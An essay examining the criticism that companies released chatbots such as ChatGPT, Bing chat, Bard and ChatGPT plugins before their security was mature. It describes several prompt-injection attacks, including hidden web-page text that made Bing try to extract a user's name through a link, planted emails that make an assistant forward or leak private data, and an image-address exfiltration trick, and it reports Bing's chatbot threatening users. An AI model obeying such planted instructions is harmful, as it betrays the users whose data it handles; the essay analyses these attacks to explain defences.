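# Early release of AI systems before their security is mature: the criticism and the counterarguments

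## The chatbot releases of 2022 and 2023 and what security means for them

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The chatbots released to the public from late 2022 onwards run on large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. Several companies released such systems knowing that they had serious security weaknesses the companies could not yet fix or had not tried to fix, a practice called "early release" here. Critics say that the companies neglected security and left other people to deal with the consequences. Defenders reply that people would have misused such systems anyway, and that developers learn to defend a system faster when the public uses it than when it stays in a laboratory.

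"Security" has at least four meanings in this dispute, and one kind of weakness may need a quite different fix from another. The releases came close together, and the chatbots' capabilities changed a good deal over that period.

### The release wave

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, free of charge, on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called the release a research preview and invited feedback, with a contest that paid up to $500 in credits. It also said that it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, but that it expected the model to carry out harmful instructions some of the time and its separate content filter to miss some unsafe material. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the product "very much a research release" in a thread that Willison (2025) later quoted. OpenAI had come close to shelving the chatbot that autumn, but a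 million people signed up within five days of its release.

Microsoft followed on 7 February 2023 by adding a chatbot, built on a newer OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing. It began with a limited preview and a waiting list, and planned to reach millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot searched the web and fed text from the pages it found into the model, so the model read material that neither Microsoft nor the user had written. In its announcement, Microsoft listed misinformation, content blocking, data safety and discriminatory content as problems its teams were working on, but did not mention hostile text on web pages.

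Meta took a different approach with LLaMA, a family of language models it announced on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts and that make up the model). *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said that Meta would grant researchers access case by case, under a noncommercial licence, to "prevent misuse". On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. Meta did not deny the leak, defended its policy of sharing with researchers and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. The leak made LLaMA in practice an open-weight model, which anyone can download and its developer therefore cannot monitor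 or withdraw.

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice-presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it an early experiment and included an example of its mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a house plant.

Two days later OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside tools and services. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023) reported that a "small set" of users would get them first. One plugin let the model read web pages, another let it run code, and others let it act through services such as Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. Before the launch OpenAI had put the plugins through red-teaming, in which a developer invites people to attack a system to find its weaknesses before hostile attackers do. The testers found that plugins without safeguards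 could carry out prompt injection (planted instructions, discussed below), send fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information that users gave them. OpenAI responded by restricting the plugins, and it widened access gradually. Its own browsing plugin could fetch pages but not fill in forms, and its code-running plugin had no internet access. OpenAI has since retired plugins.

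ChatGPT gained plugins less than four months after its release. The first version read what its user typed or pasted and wrote an answer. By late March, a small group of people had a version that read strangers' web pages and could act on other companies' systems. That change matters more for security than the growth in the number of users because of how these models work.

### One stream of text

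A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Hsiao and Collins described Bard in much the same way, and added that the choice is partly random because always taking the most probable word makes answers uncreative. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further using people's rankings of rival answers. This kind of training shifts the probabilities so that a request tends to be followed by a helpful reply, but the model still generates text by the same procedure.

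Everything a language model takes into account has to be in one sequence of text. A company that builds an application on the model writes standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. The user's message follows them, along with the text of any web page or document the user wants the model to consult. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that instructions and input arrive in the same format, as strings of ordinary language, so the model cannot tell them apart by type.

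Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written website passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers prevent this by writing the command in advance, with blanks for the user's input, and sending that input separately so that the database treats it only as values. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

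Developers have tried to build the missing separation by marking which part of the text comes from whom and training models to give the developer's part priority. The NCSC objects that such methods impose a distinction on a technology that has none of its own. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) gave a small demonstration in April 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which had a separate field for the system prompt. He used that field to tell the model to translate everything into French. Then, as the user, he typed a passage that imitated the label of a system instruction and asked for the English of an eighteenth-century pirate. GPT-4 produced pirate English. One such success shows that the separation can fail but not how often, though how often matters much less to an attacker who can keep trying freely.

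### Four kinds of security

The most familiar kind of security is the ordinary security of the service, which matters for chatbots as it does for banks and online shops. The company holds customers' accounts, payment details and stored conversations. An outsider may try to steal this data, or a fault may show one customer's data to another, and in both cases the customers are harmed. Engineers fix the problem by finding and correcting the faulty code, and they can usually verify that the particular hole is closed.

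A prompt injection is text that a third party plants in material a model reads, and that the model obeys as if it were an instruction. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to summarise a new email from Ben, and the developer has instructed the assistant to write summaries in two sentences. Ben writes that the office picnic has moved from Friday to Saturday at noon and that people should bring a chair. Below his signature, in white letters on a white background, he has added that any assistant summarising the message should also mention that he makes the best potato salad in the county.

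The software joins the developer's instruction, Ana's request and Ben's whole message, including the white letters, into one sequence. Training has made the model likely to follow instructions in the text it continues, and this text contains instructions to write a summary and to add a remark about potato salad. So Ana may well read that the picnic is on Saturday, that she should bring a chair and that Ben's potato salad is the best. Ben never touched her account, and every component ran as its programmers had written it. Ana gave no instruction about salad and could not see Ben's.

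Something very similar happened with Bing. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, used white text on his academic profile page to ask Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Willison reported that Bing then described Riedl as one.

The danger depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write a summary, the trick only adds a compliment to Ben. If it can also search a mailbox and send messages, an attacker can use the same trick to target Ana's private correspondence. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, from May 2023, Willison reported the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT's plugins. A plugin's developer is another possible attacker. Iqbal, in an evaluation of the platform, pointed out that third parties write plugins and that nobody should trust them implicitly.

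The person harmed by a prompt injection is usually the user, or the organisation whose data the user has opened to the assistant. It is less clear how to fix the problem. Filters catch many attacks, but Willison objected that a determined attacker will find, and probably publish, a way past a filter that works 95 per cent of the time. He suggested that an assistant should show the user any email before sending it, but admitted that an attacker might still get the user to click on a malicious link. The NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, advises regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an agent that somebody else can trick into misusing its authority. On that view, the developer makes the repair outside the model, by assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what the model can reach when they do.

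A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its guardrails forbid. Guardrails are any training, filters or rules meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. The user is the attacker, and the victim is normally someone outside the conversation whom the output helps to injure. Often there is no victim, since many people try jailbreaks for fun. Developers respond by training the model to refuse the trick or by adding a filter that recognises it. This can make known tricks fail, but it cannot show that no others remain, because people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it admitted to a problem broader than jailbreaks, which was that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions even when they were stated plainly.

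The technical literature uses the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. According to the security firm Pillar Security, two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list of risks and MITRE's ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection because both manipulate a model through crafted input. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls an injection "direct" when the attacker types into the chat and "indirect" when the instruction sits in a document. Willison (2024), who coined the term, objected to conflating prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text.

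Even Willison's test classifies one kind of case awkwardly. A user who types a command for pirate English into a translation app has overridden the developer's instructions, so the test counts this as an injection, even though the user has changed only the behaviour of the program he is using. Asking who planted the text is a better way to work out whom a weakness harms. The user is the likely victim if a third party planted it, but if the user did, the case belongs with jailbreaks.

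The last task is detecting misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a working chatbot to harm others, rather than attacking the chatbot itself. The victims may never have used a chatbot. A polite reminder about an unpaid invoice is ordinary business when a supplier sends it and fraud when an impostor does, and the wording can be identical. A guardrail that checks only the text therefore has little basis for telling them apart. The developer has to look for patterns across many conversations and accounts, then respond by suspending the account, warning other companies or changing the service so that the scheme is no longer profitable.

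All of that depends on the developer running the model on its own computers, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley pointed out in a June 2023 letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023). They wrote that ChatGPT refused to compose a note in which the sender pretends to be somebody's son in need of money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. OpenAI could also keep updating ChatGPT as abuse came to light, but Meta had no such control over copies of LLaMA on other people's machines. The senators granted that open access lets a larger community find and fix flaws. The leak was a failure of ordinary security, though an unusual one, because Meta had deliberately given the files to outsiders and relied on them not to share them. Its lasting effect was that Meta lost the means to detect abuse.

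### Cases that test the definitions

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history, and OpenAI took the service offline. In a report published later that week, OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, a free software library that its servers used to fetch temporary copies of user data. The servers shared a pool of connections, each of which returned answers in the order the requests were sent. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the next request on that connection received the leftover answer. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover data was of the type the next request expected, and one user saw another's information.

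At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had changed its server in a way that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. From then until 10 a.m., the fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2 per cent of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active in that period. The details were names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. The first message of a new conversation may also have become visible to another user. OpenAI gave no absolute figure, but said it believed that extremely few people's data had actually been seen by someone else. It added that there might have been a few earlier cases, which it had not confirmed.

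This was an ordinary security failure. The language model played no part in it, and an online shop that used the same library in the same way could have had the same problem. The repair was ordinary too. OpenAI and the library's maintainers corrected the code, and OpenAI added a check that the data returned belongs to the user who requested it. The episode is weaker evidence against early release than critics might wish, because nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI knew of the fault beforehand and chose to ship it anyway. It does bear on security maturity, the degree to which a developer knows its system's weaknesses, reduces them, watches for them and repairs them quickly. OpenAI's remedies included better logging and a sturdier set-up for "extreme load", which a service with so many users might already have had.

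In the same spring, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with it. Newspapers treated this as a leak, and for Samsung it was one, because the code had left the company for OpenAI's servers. Samsung's control over its own secrets failed, but the chatbot's security did not fail by any of the four definitions. Nobody attacked the model, no planted text misled it, no guardrail failed, and the employees meant no harm. It was up to Samsung to fix the problem, through rules for staff or a version of the tool that kept the data in-house.

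Critics could object that this is too lenient on OpenAI, since a product that invites people to paste in whatever they are working on will collect secrets. That is a fair criticism of the design, and it makes ordinary security more important. Code in a stored conversation is only as safe as the system that stores it, and the fault of 20 March had shown strangers some of the stored data.

Bing's "Sydney" conversations are the most famous case and the hardest to classify. Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot. Within days of the launch, users were publishing exchanges in which it insulted, argued with or threatened them. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, used one of its lines as his title: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, wrote that his conversation had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep, as GeekWire reported.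 In its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft attributed the trouble to sessions of fifteen or more questions. It said that very long exchanges could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to adopt the user's tone. Microsoft then announced, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, a limit of five exchanges per session and fifty per day. The limit did not change the model's tendencies, but it ended conversations before they became long enough to cause the trouble, and Microsoft expected few people to miss the longer sessions. Bard limited conversation length from its first day.

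Whether this was a security failure depends on what the user was doing. When a user set out to provoke the chatbot into saying what Microsoft had tried to prevent, it was a jailbreak, and a nearly harmless one. When the chatbot turned hostile toward someone who was only asking questions, there was no attacker, so it was a malfunction. The system was unreliable and unpleasant, and it distressed some of its users. Critics can fairly cite the malfunction as a reason to doubt that Microsoft had tested long conversations enough before the launch, but it is little evidence of whether an attacker could make Bing act against its users.

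By 1 March 2023, Kai Greshake and other researchers had attacked the version of Bing chat that appeared beside a web page in Microsoft's browser and, with the user's permission, read the page (Willison, 2023). They hid an instruction in the page as invisible text. The chatbot then tried to learn the user's name and get the user to click on a link that would send the name to the attacker. It did this in a friendly manner, with a pirate accent that the researchers had asked for. The conversation was not alarming in itself, but it was a clear failure of security against prompt injection in a product that Microsoft was about to offer to millions. The limit of five exchanges per conversation would have shortened such an attack without removing the vulnerability.

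### What "early" can mean

People who say that a company released a chatbot too early may mean that it knew of a flaw and could have fixed it, but released the chatbot anyway. This is the simplest charge and the easiest to settle with evidence, because it depends on what the developer knew and what a fix would have required. The bug of 20 March does not fit this charge. Whether the harmful replies that OpenAI warned about in advance fit it depends on how many more of them a few more months of work would have prevented.

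Critics who call a release "too early" may instead mean that the product had not yet met some security standard. By 2022 ordinary web security had many standards, especially for payment data, and a chatbot's accounts and billing pages can be held to the same rules as any other company's. There was no generally accepted threshold for jailbreaks and prompt injection, so each company decided for itself whether its product was good enough. "Too early" in this sense is partly a complaint about the companies and partly a complaint that nobody had set a standard.

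A release can also be early in the sense that nobody yet knows how to make the product secure. Prompt injection is the clear example. In April 2023 Willison knew of no defence that was certain to work, and more than two and a half years later the NCSC doubted that a complete one would ever exist. A developer who waits for a complete defence may never release, so "wait until it is fixed" is a much larger demand here than it was for the redis-py bug. However, the developer can release the chatbot without the capabilities that make the weakness dangerous. OpenAI did a little of this when it kept its browsing plugin from filling in forms. It acknowledged that the restriction reduced the risk without removing it. The plugin could still request web pages, and the address in a request can carry private data out.

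## The case that security was neglected

Critics have seldom set out the charge of neglect step by step, but most versions of it rest on four claims:

1. The companies knew of the weaknesses before they released their systems.
2. Waiting, or launching with fewer functions, would have reduced the harm.
3. The companies launched when they did mainly because of competition.
4. The launches exposed people who had not accepted the risk.

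Anyone who accepts all four claims has to conclude that the companies knowingly exposed other people to a risk the companies could have lowered, and did so to get ahead of rivals. Without that knowledge and the ability to lower the risk, the same events would be bad luck. The claim about competition rules out the excuse that the companies took a known risk for the public's benefit. The claim about exposure shows that the risk reaches people who never chose to try an experimental product, such as someone whose emails are in a friend's mailbox when the friend connects it to a chatbot.

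ChatGPT, Bing and the plugins had different weaknesses, and their makers had received different warnings, so the charge of neglect could be true of some launches but not others.

### What the companies knew

Researchers had been finding ways to fool machine-learning models for about a decade before ChatGPT. For language models, they had found "universal adversarial triggers", strings of tokens that push a model towards a particular output whatever text they are added to. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that attacks on commercial AI systems were already happening and that engineers, with rare exceptions, had treated protection as an afterthought.

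Some warnings came from inside the companies. In one paper, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor who worked part-time at Google, used mathematical theorems to argue that the largest models are more vulnerable to attack than smaller ones. He added that they pose unusual privacy risks because they have probably had access to private data. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Google had refused in January 2022 to let him publish the paper, and that he then released it through the École Polytechnique. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reproduces the article.

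This general knowledge gave a company reason to expect that attackers could fool its model, but it did not show how they would do so in a given product. A more specific warning came in September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT's release, when Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an order to do something else. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the technique and explained why it was a security problem. People were already building software on GPT-3, and anyone who could enter text into it could override the developer's instructions or get the model to print them.

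The public began using prompt injection within days. A recruitment firm had released a Twitter bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president and accuse a senator of being the Zodiac Killer. Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (16 September 2022) that he knew how to beat older kinds of injection attack but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

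This problem was already publicly known when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and OpenAI acknowledged others in its launch post. Critics are therefore right that the company knew about the problem when it released ChatGPT. This doesn't help their case much, though, because planted text could reach the first version only if the user pasted it in.

Bing's chatbot fetched text that strangers had written. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes how a stranger could exploit this. The researchers first posted the study in February 2023, the month the chatbot launched, and revised it in May. They built a chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools to search the web, open URLs, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. Every tool returned material the researchers had prepared, so the tests involved no real systems. They say they developed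 these mock-ups before Bing's chatbot or the plugins existed, as guesses at future products.

The attempt to coax out a user's name was one of several attacks that worked on Bing itself. Others made the chatbot summarise search results wrongly, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or offer a fake gift card that required the user to "verify" an account. The researchers ran these attacks through the browser sidebar, on pages stored on their own computers. The planted text often stated only a goal. In one session the goal was to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and Bing asked a supposed journalist about his work, then later used his answers to press him to follow a link. In the mock-up, a planted email made the assistant forward the attack to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would.

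These experiments showed that such attacks could work, but not how often. Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates, which they thought were hard to measure in a long conversation. They did report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. For ethical reasons they planted no prompts on public websites, so they did not test whether Bing would pick up an attack through an ordinary search. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code, was much less effective in larger programs. They reported the weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft.

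One result was that Bing ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak but followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. Microsoft had apparently filtered users' messages and the model's replies without considering the other text the model would process.

Microsoft may have known about planted instructions and launched anyway, or it may not have thought of them; that gap is consistent with either. Defenders can point out that the study appeared in the same month as the product, and that its authors described this route of attack as completely uninvestigated. Greshake told Vice that the importance of separating trusted from untrusted input "was underestimated", which is a milder charge than knowing disregard. According to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work and could have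 settled the matter, did not comment on whether his team had found any evidence of indirect prompt injection before the launch.

Critics reply that a company can neglect a flaw without knowing about it, because it is answerable for what competent staff would have found if they had looked. The relevant information had been public since September 2022, when Willison's *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) traced the fault to combining a developer's instructions with "untrusted input from elsewhere". Nearly everything a search engine takes in is input of that kind. Greshake and colleagues called it a grey area whether they had discovered a new vulnerability, since everyone already knew that text steers these models. Microsoft also had specialists to ask. Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson, who had attacked AI systems together as Microsoft colleagues, called the state of AI security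 "pitiable" in a book quoted in an August 2023 Associated Press report, which Fortune carried.

The reply seems right, but critics can still say that Microsoft should have known about the danger, even though they have no public proof that it did. With the plugins, critics don't have to infer that OpenAI knew, because its own testers had reported the danger before the launch. OpenAI restricted some functions and released the plugins anyway.

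Some of the best-known evidence of ignored warnings concerns dangers other than poor security. About ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. In March 2023, two reviewers at Google recommended blocking Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Both episodes, reported by The New York Times, are evidence that managers overrode objections, but not that anyone had warned them about hijacked assistants.

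### Whether waiting would have helped

Nobody could say what the companies should have waited for, because prompt injection had no certain fix like the one for SQL injection. Willison argued that a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is no good against people who are trying to get past it. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 95 per cent for 300. A real attacker may well do better by learning from failures and copying other people's successes. Willison also pointed out that a new version of the model may interpret text differently, so a developer has to retest every defence after each upgrade.

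Greshake and colleagues considered several defences. One of the most natural is to have a second model remove instructions from web pages before the main model reads them, but they found that this creates a dilemma. If the second model is good at following instructions, an attacker can give it instructions too. If the developer picks a less capable model to avoid this, it may miss instructions disguised in a code, and the researchers had already got an encoded attack past Bing. They found it hard to imagine a foolproof solution.

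People inside the industry reached a similar view. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) attacked more than 100 generative AI products for Microsoft and drew eight lessons. The last, as listed by Schneier (2025) in *On Generative AI Security*, is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

The lack of a complete fix is a strong argument against waiting for one, but a weak argument against launching with fewer functions. The expected harm from planted instructions is roughly N × p × D, where N is the number of times people use the system on hostile text, p is the chance that the planted instruction works, and D is the damage when it does. Research on the model lowers p, but nobody knew how to bring it to zero. D depends largely on what the developer has connected the model to, which the developer can decide before launch.

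Willison had drawn this distinction before ChatGPT existed. He asked whether anyone cares if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. He thought a defence that worked 95 per cent of the time might be good enough for some applications, while in others a person should approve any dangerous step. He urged caution for developers whose programs posted the model's output in public or ran it as code. He also accepted that there may be systems nobody should build until a robust solution exists.

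Willison's examples from the spring of 2023 show how connecting an AI assistant to more tools increases the risk. The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* describes one in which the assistant can read, send and delete email. An attacker emails the user a message that tells the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to him, then delete them and the message itself. In another, the user has installed one plugin that reads email and one that queries a company's database. A planted email could make the model look up the most valuable customers and hide their details in the address of a link, which sends the data to the attacker when the user clicks on it. Each plugin may be acceptable alone, but Willison worried most about the growing number of combinations. Neither attack would affect someone who used the assistant without connecting a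 mailbox or database.

How much a restricted launch would have achieved therefore depends on the product. The first ChatGPT was already close to the restricted version that critics recommend, so they have little to criticize about its release as far as planted text is concerned. They have a good case against the plugin release, because OpenAI could have kept services that read private data apart from services that send data out. It moved partway toward this by running its browsing and code tools separately from the general plugin system, which Willison presumed was meant to prevent malicious interactions of this kind.

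Bing is a harder case because a search chatbot needs to read web pages, so Microsoft could not have removed the exposure and kept the product. It could have taken smaller steps, such as displaying link addresses in full, since the attempts to steal information in Greshake's experiments could exploit links whose visible text hid the real address. It could also have held back the sidebar until it had tested it against hostile pages. Neither measure would have stopped a planted instruction from falsifying a summary.

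Restricting a system's functions also leaves some attacks possible. Roman Samoilenko, a developer, demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that needed no plugins. When a visitor copies text from the attacker's website, a script adds an instruction to the copied text, and the visitor pastes it into the chat without noticing. If ChatGPT follows the instruction, it includes a tiny image in its answer, with an address that contains details from the conversation. When the browser loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker. Few people would have considered displaying images a dangerous function, but blocking images from unknown addresses would have stopped this leak too. The attack therefore fits the claim in dispute, which is only that fewer functions would have reduced the harm.

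Extra months before release did help with jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published pairs of answers from an early version and the finished one. The finished model declined several requests that the early version had answered, such as one for advice on laundering money undetected. OpenAI chose the examples, so they don't show a rate of improvement, and it acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked, but the examples are evidence that time before release is not always wasted.

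For the launches of 2022 and 2023, the claim that companies could have avoided harm is mostly a claim about risk, and a defender may ask what harm there was to reduce. In September 2025 The Economist quoted Willison as saying that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Its example of an actual failure was DPD, a delivery firm that switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear. Tom Bonner, of the security firm HiddenLayer, had offered one explanation in 2023, telling the Associated Press that companies barely disclosed serious hacks any more and could "sweep things under the rug". He may be right, but undisclosed losses cannot support a claim about their size.

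### Why the companies launched when they did

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT after its staff heard a rumour that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was building a chatbot. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press, which interviewed Hao. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Hao and Warzel wrote that many employees who were not directly involved in the launch, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened. Other employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

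Judging by the bets, OpenAI expected fewer than 100,000 users, so it was hardly trying to capture the market and may have seen the release as the small experiment it announced. But it underestimated by a factor of at least ten how many people it would expose to a system with known faults. The fact that safety staff did not know about the launch is weak evidence about motive but better evidence of neglect, because they could not review a release they did not know about.

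According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which summarises a later Atlantic article, Altman pushed for the launch both to beat competitors and to observe real-world use, despite staff concerns about readiness. A company can wait a few months and still learn from public use, but it may lose the chance to be first. Competition may therefore explain the launch date, even if Altman decided to release ChatGPT because he wanted to see how people would use it.

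OpenAI's best answer to this criticism is the delay before it released GPT-4. It said that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, partly out of concern that a race would lower safety standards. In August 2022, it had begun recruiting outside experts to test the model. If OpenAI had cared only about speed, it probably would not have held back its strongest model during the months when ChatGPT was attracting worldwide attention.

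The delay is evidence of restraint, but two facts weaken that evidence. Forecasters engaged by OpenAI predicted that delaying another six months would reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI launched without the further delay. The public could also use GPT-4 earlier than OpenAI's announcement suggests, because Bing's chatbot ran on a version of it from February, about five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. OpenAI seems to have rushed the product it thought minor, even though it was careful with its most capable model.

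In Microsoft's case, critics usually cite an email seen by The New York Times, in which Sam Schillace, a technology executive at the company, wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things that could be fixed later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". The email plainly expresses the attitude that critics complain of, but Schillace sent it in March 2023, a month after Bing's launch, so it cannot directly explain that launch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and had then pushed every product team to adopt it, so ChatGPT's later success may have set Microsoft's pace but did not start the plan.

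Five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own responsible AI guidelines. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, replied that six years of work on AI and ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully", and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

The clearest evidence that competition changed a company's behaviour comes from Google, whose actions can be compared before and after ChatGPT appeared. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but did not release it. Three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times that Google had judged it too risky. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's chief lawyer told the executives who reviewed new technology that releasing AI was "the company priority". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described a "code red" at Google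 and a proposed "green lane" to shorten the assessment of possible harms. It also described memos in which Meta employees urged their company to speed up its approvals.

When the two reviewers recommended blocking Bard, Jen Gennai, the director of Google's responsible innovation group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks, according to people familiar with the process. Gennai disputed this, saying that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes in the document and added risks to it. Google's technology had also improved between 2020 and 2023, which may account for part of the change but does not explain why the company wanted its reviews to go faster.

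Competition explains the timing of Bard's launch well and of Bing's fairly well, and it was probably one of two motives for ChatGPT's. But a company in a hurry can still ship a secure product, so a competitive motive does not establish neglect. Bad motives make a careless launch worse, though critics still have to show that the launch was careless, and an embarrassing email is not enough to do that.

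### What the critics asked for

Most of the security researchers who criticised the launches wanted companies to change how they built their systems. In April 2023 Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that letting chatbots browse and act on the internet would be "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had got Bing to mention cows in his biography by hiding a request on his web page. He said the companies were taking a "whack-a-mole approach", dealing with each attack as it appeared, when they should have done much more research in advance. Siva Kumar, speaking for Microsoft, conceded that there was "no silver bullet". Google and OpenAI declined to comment on how they were fixing the security gaps.

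Willison made the more modest request that developers understand prompt injection and be ready to explain how their products account for it. He also wanted assistants to show users the text they were assembling, so users would have at least a small chance of spotting an attack.

The best-known wording of the criticism, that security "was an afterthought", comes from the headline of an August 2023 Associated Press article, Bajak's *Don't expect quick fixes in 'red-teaming' of AI models*. The article covered a contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, where some 2,200 people tried to find flaws in eight leading language models. Gary McGraw, a veteran of software security, told Bajak that it was tempting to pretend that developers could "sprinkle some magic security dust" on a finished system or secure it with patches afterward. Bruce Schneier of Harvard compared the state of the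 field with computer security thirty years earlier. Both remarks support building security in from the start, but neither is a demand that companies withdraw their chatbots.

In November 2023 two government cyber agencies, Britain's NCSC and the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for much the same in joint guidelines for AI developers on what they call security by design. They wanted developers to treat security as a core requirement from the first design decisions to daily operation, to take responsibility for their customers' security, and to release a system only after testing it. A company could follow the guidelines and still release a chatbot without a complete defence against prompt injection, provided it had planned for its defences to fail.

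Most calls for a halt came from people other than the security critics. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI, which they said posed "profound risks to society and humanity". They worried mainly about systems more capable than GPT-4, and the pause would have left ChatGPT and Bing running with all the weaknesses Greshake and Willison had described. El Mhamdi's position was somewhere between the two groups. He resigned from Google in 2023, said that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits, and called what the companies were doing "premature deployment".

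Defenders sometimes reply to the engineers that no pause would have produced a fix, as if the engineers had signed the letter. That is a fair reply to someone who wants all releases to stop until the models are secure. It does not answer Narayanan's complaint about research or Willison's about email, because a company can fund research and restrict email access while keeping its chatbot open to the public.

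The engineers' criticism continued after the first wave of launches. Fortune (2025) reported in February that hackers from DEF CON still found AI systems far too easy to break into and wanted a fundamental overhaul of security practice. That September, The Economist wrote that companies were rolling out powerful new tools with the "lethal trifecta" built in from the start. Willison uses the phrase for an assistant that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. A developer can prevent this combination by withholding any one of the three abilities.

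## Who pays when flaws are fixed after release

The charge of neglect depends partly on developers' motives, which are hard to prove, but critics can also make an economic argument that does not. A developer that launches first keeps much of the gain, while other people bear much of the damage from the remaining flaws, so a developer that sensibly follows its own interests will launch sooner than is best for everyone. Whether this is true depends on who else gains from an early launch and how much of the damage the law makes the developer pay for.

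### Anderson's argument from incentives

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first example was disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

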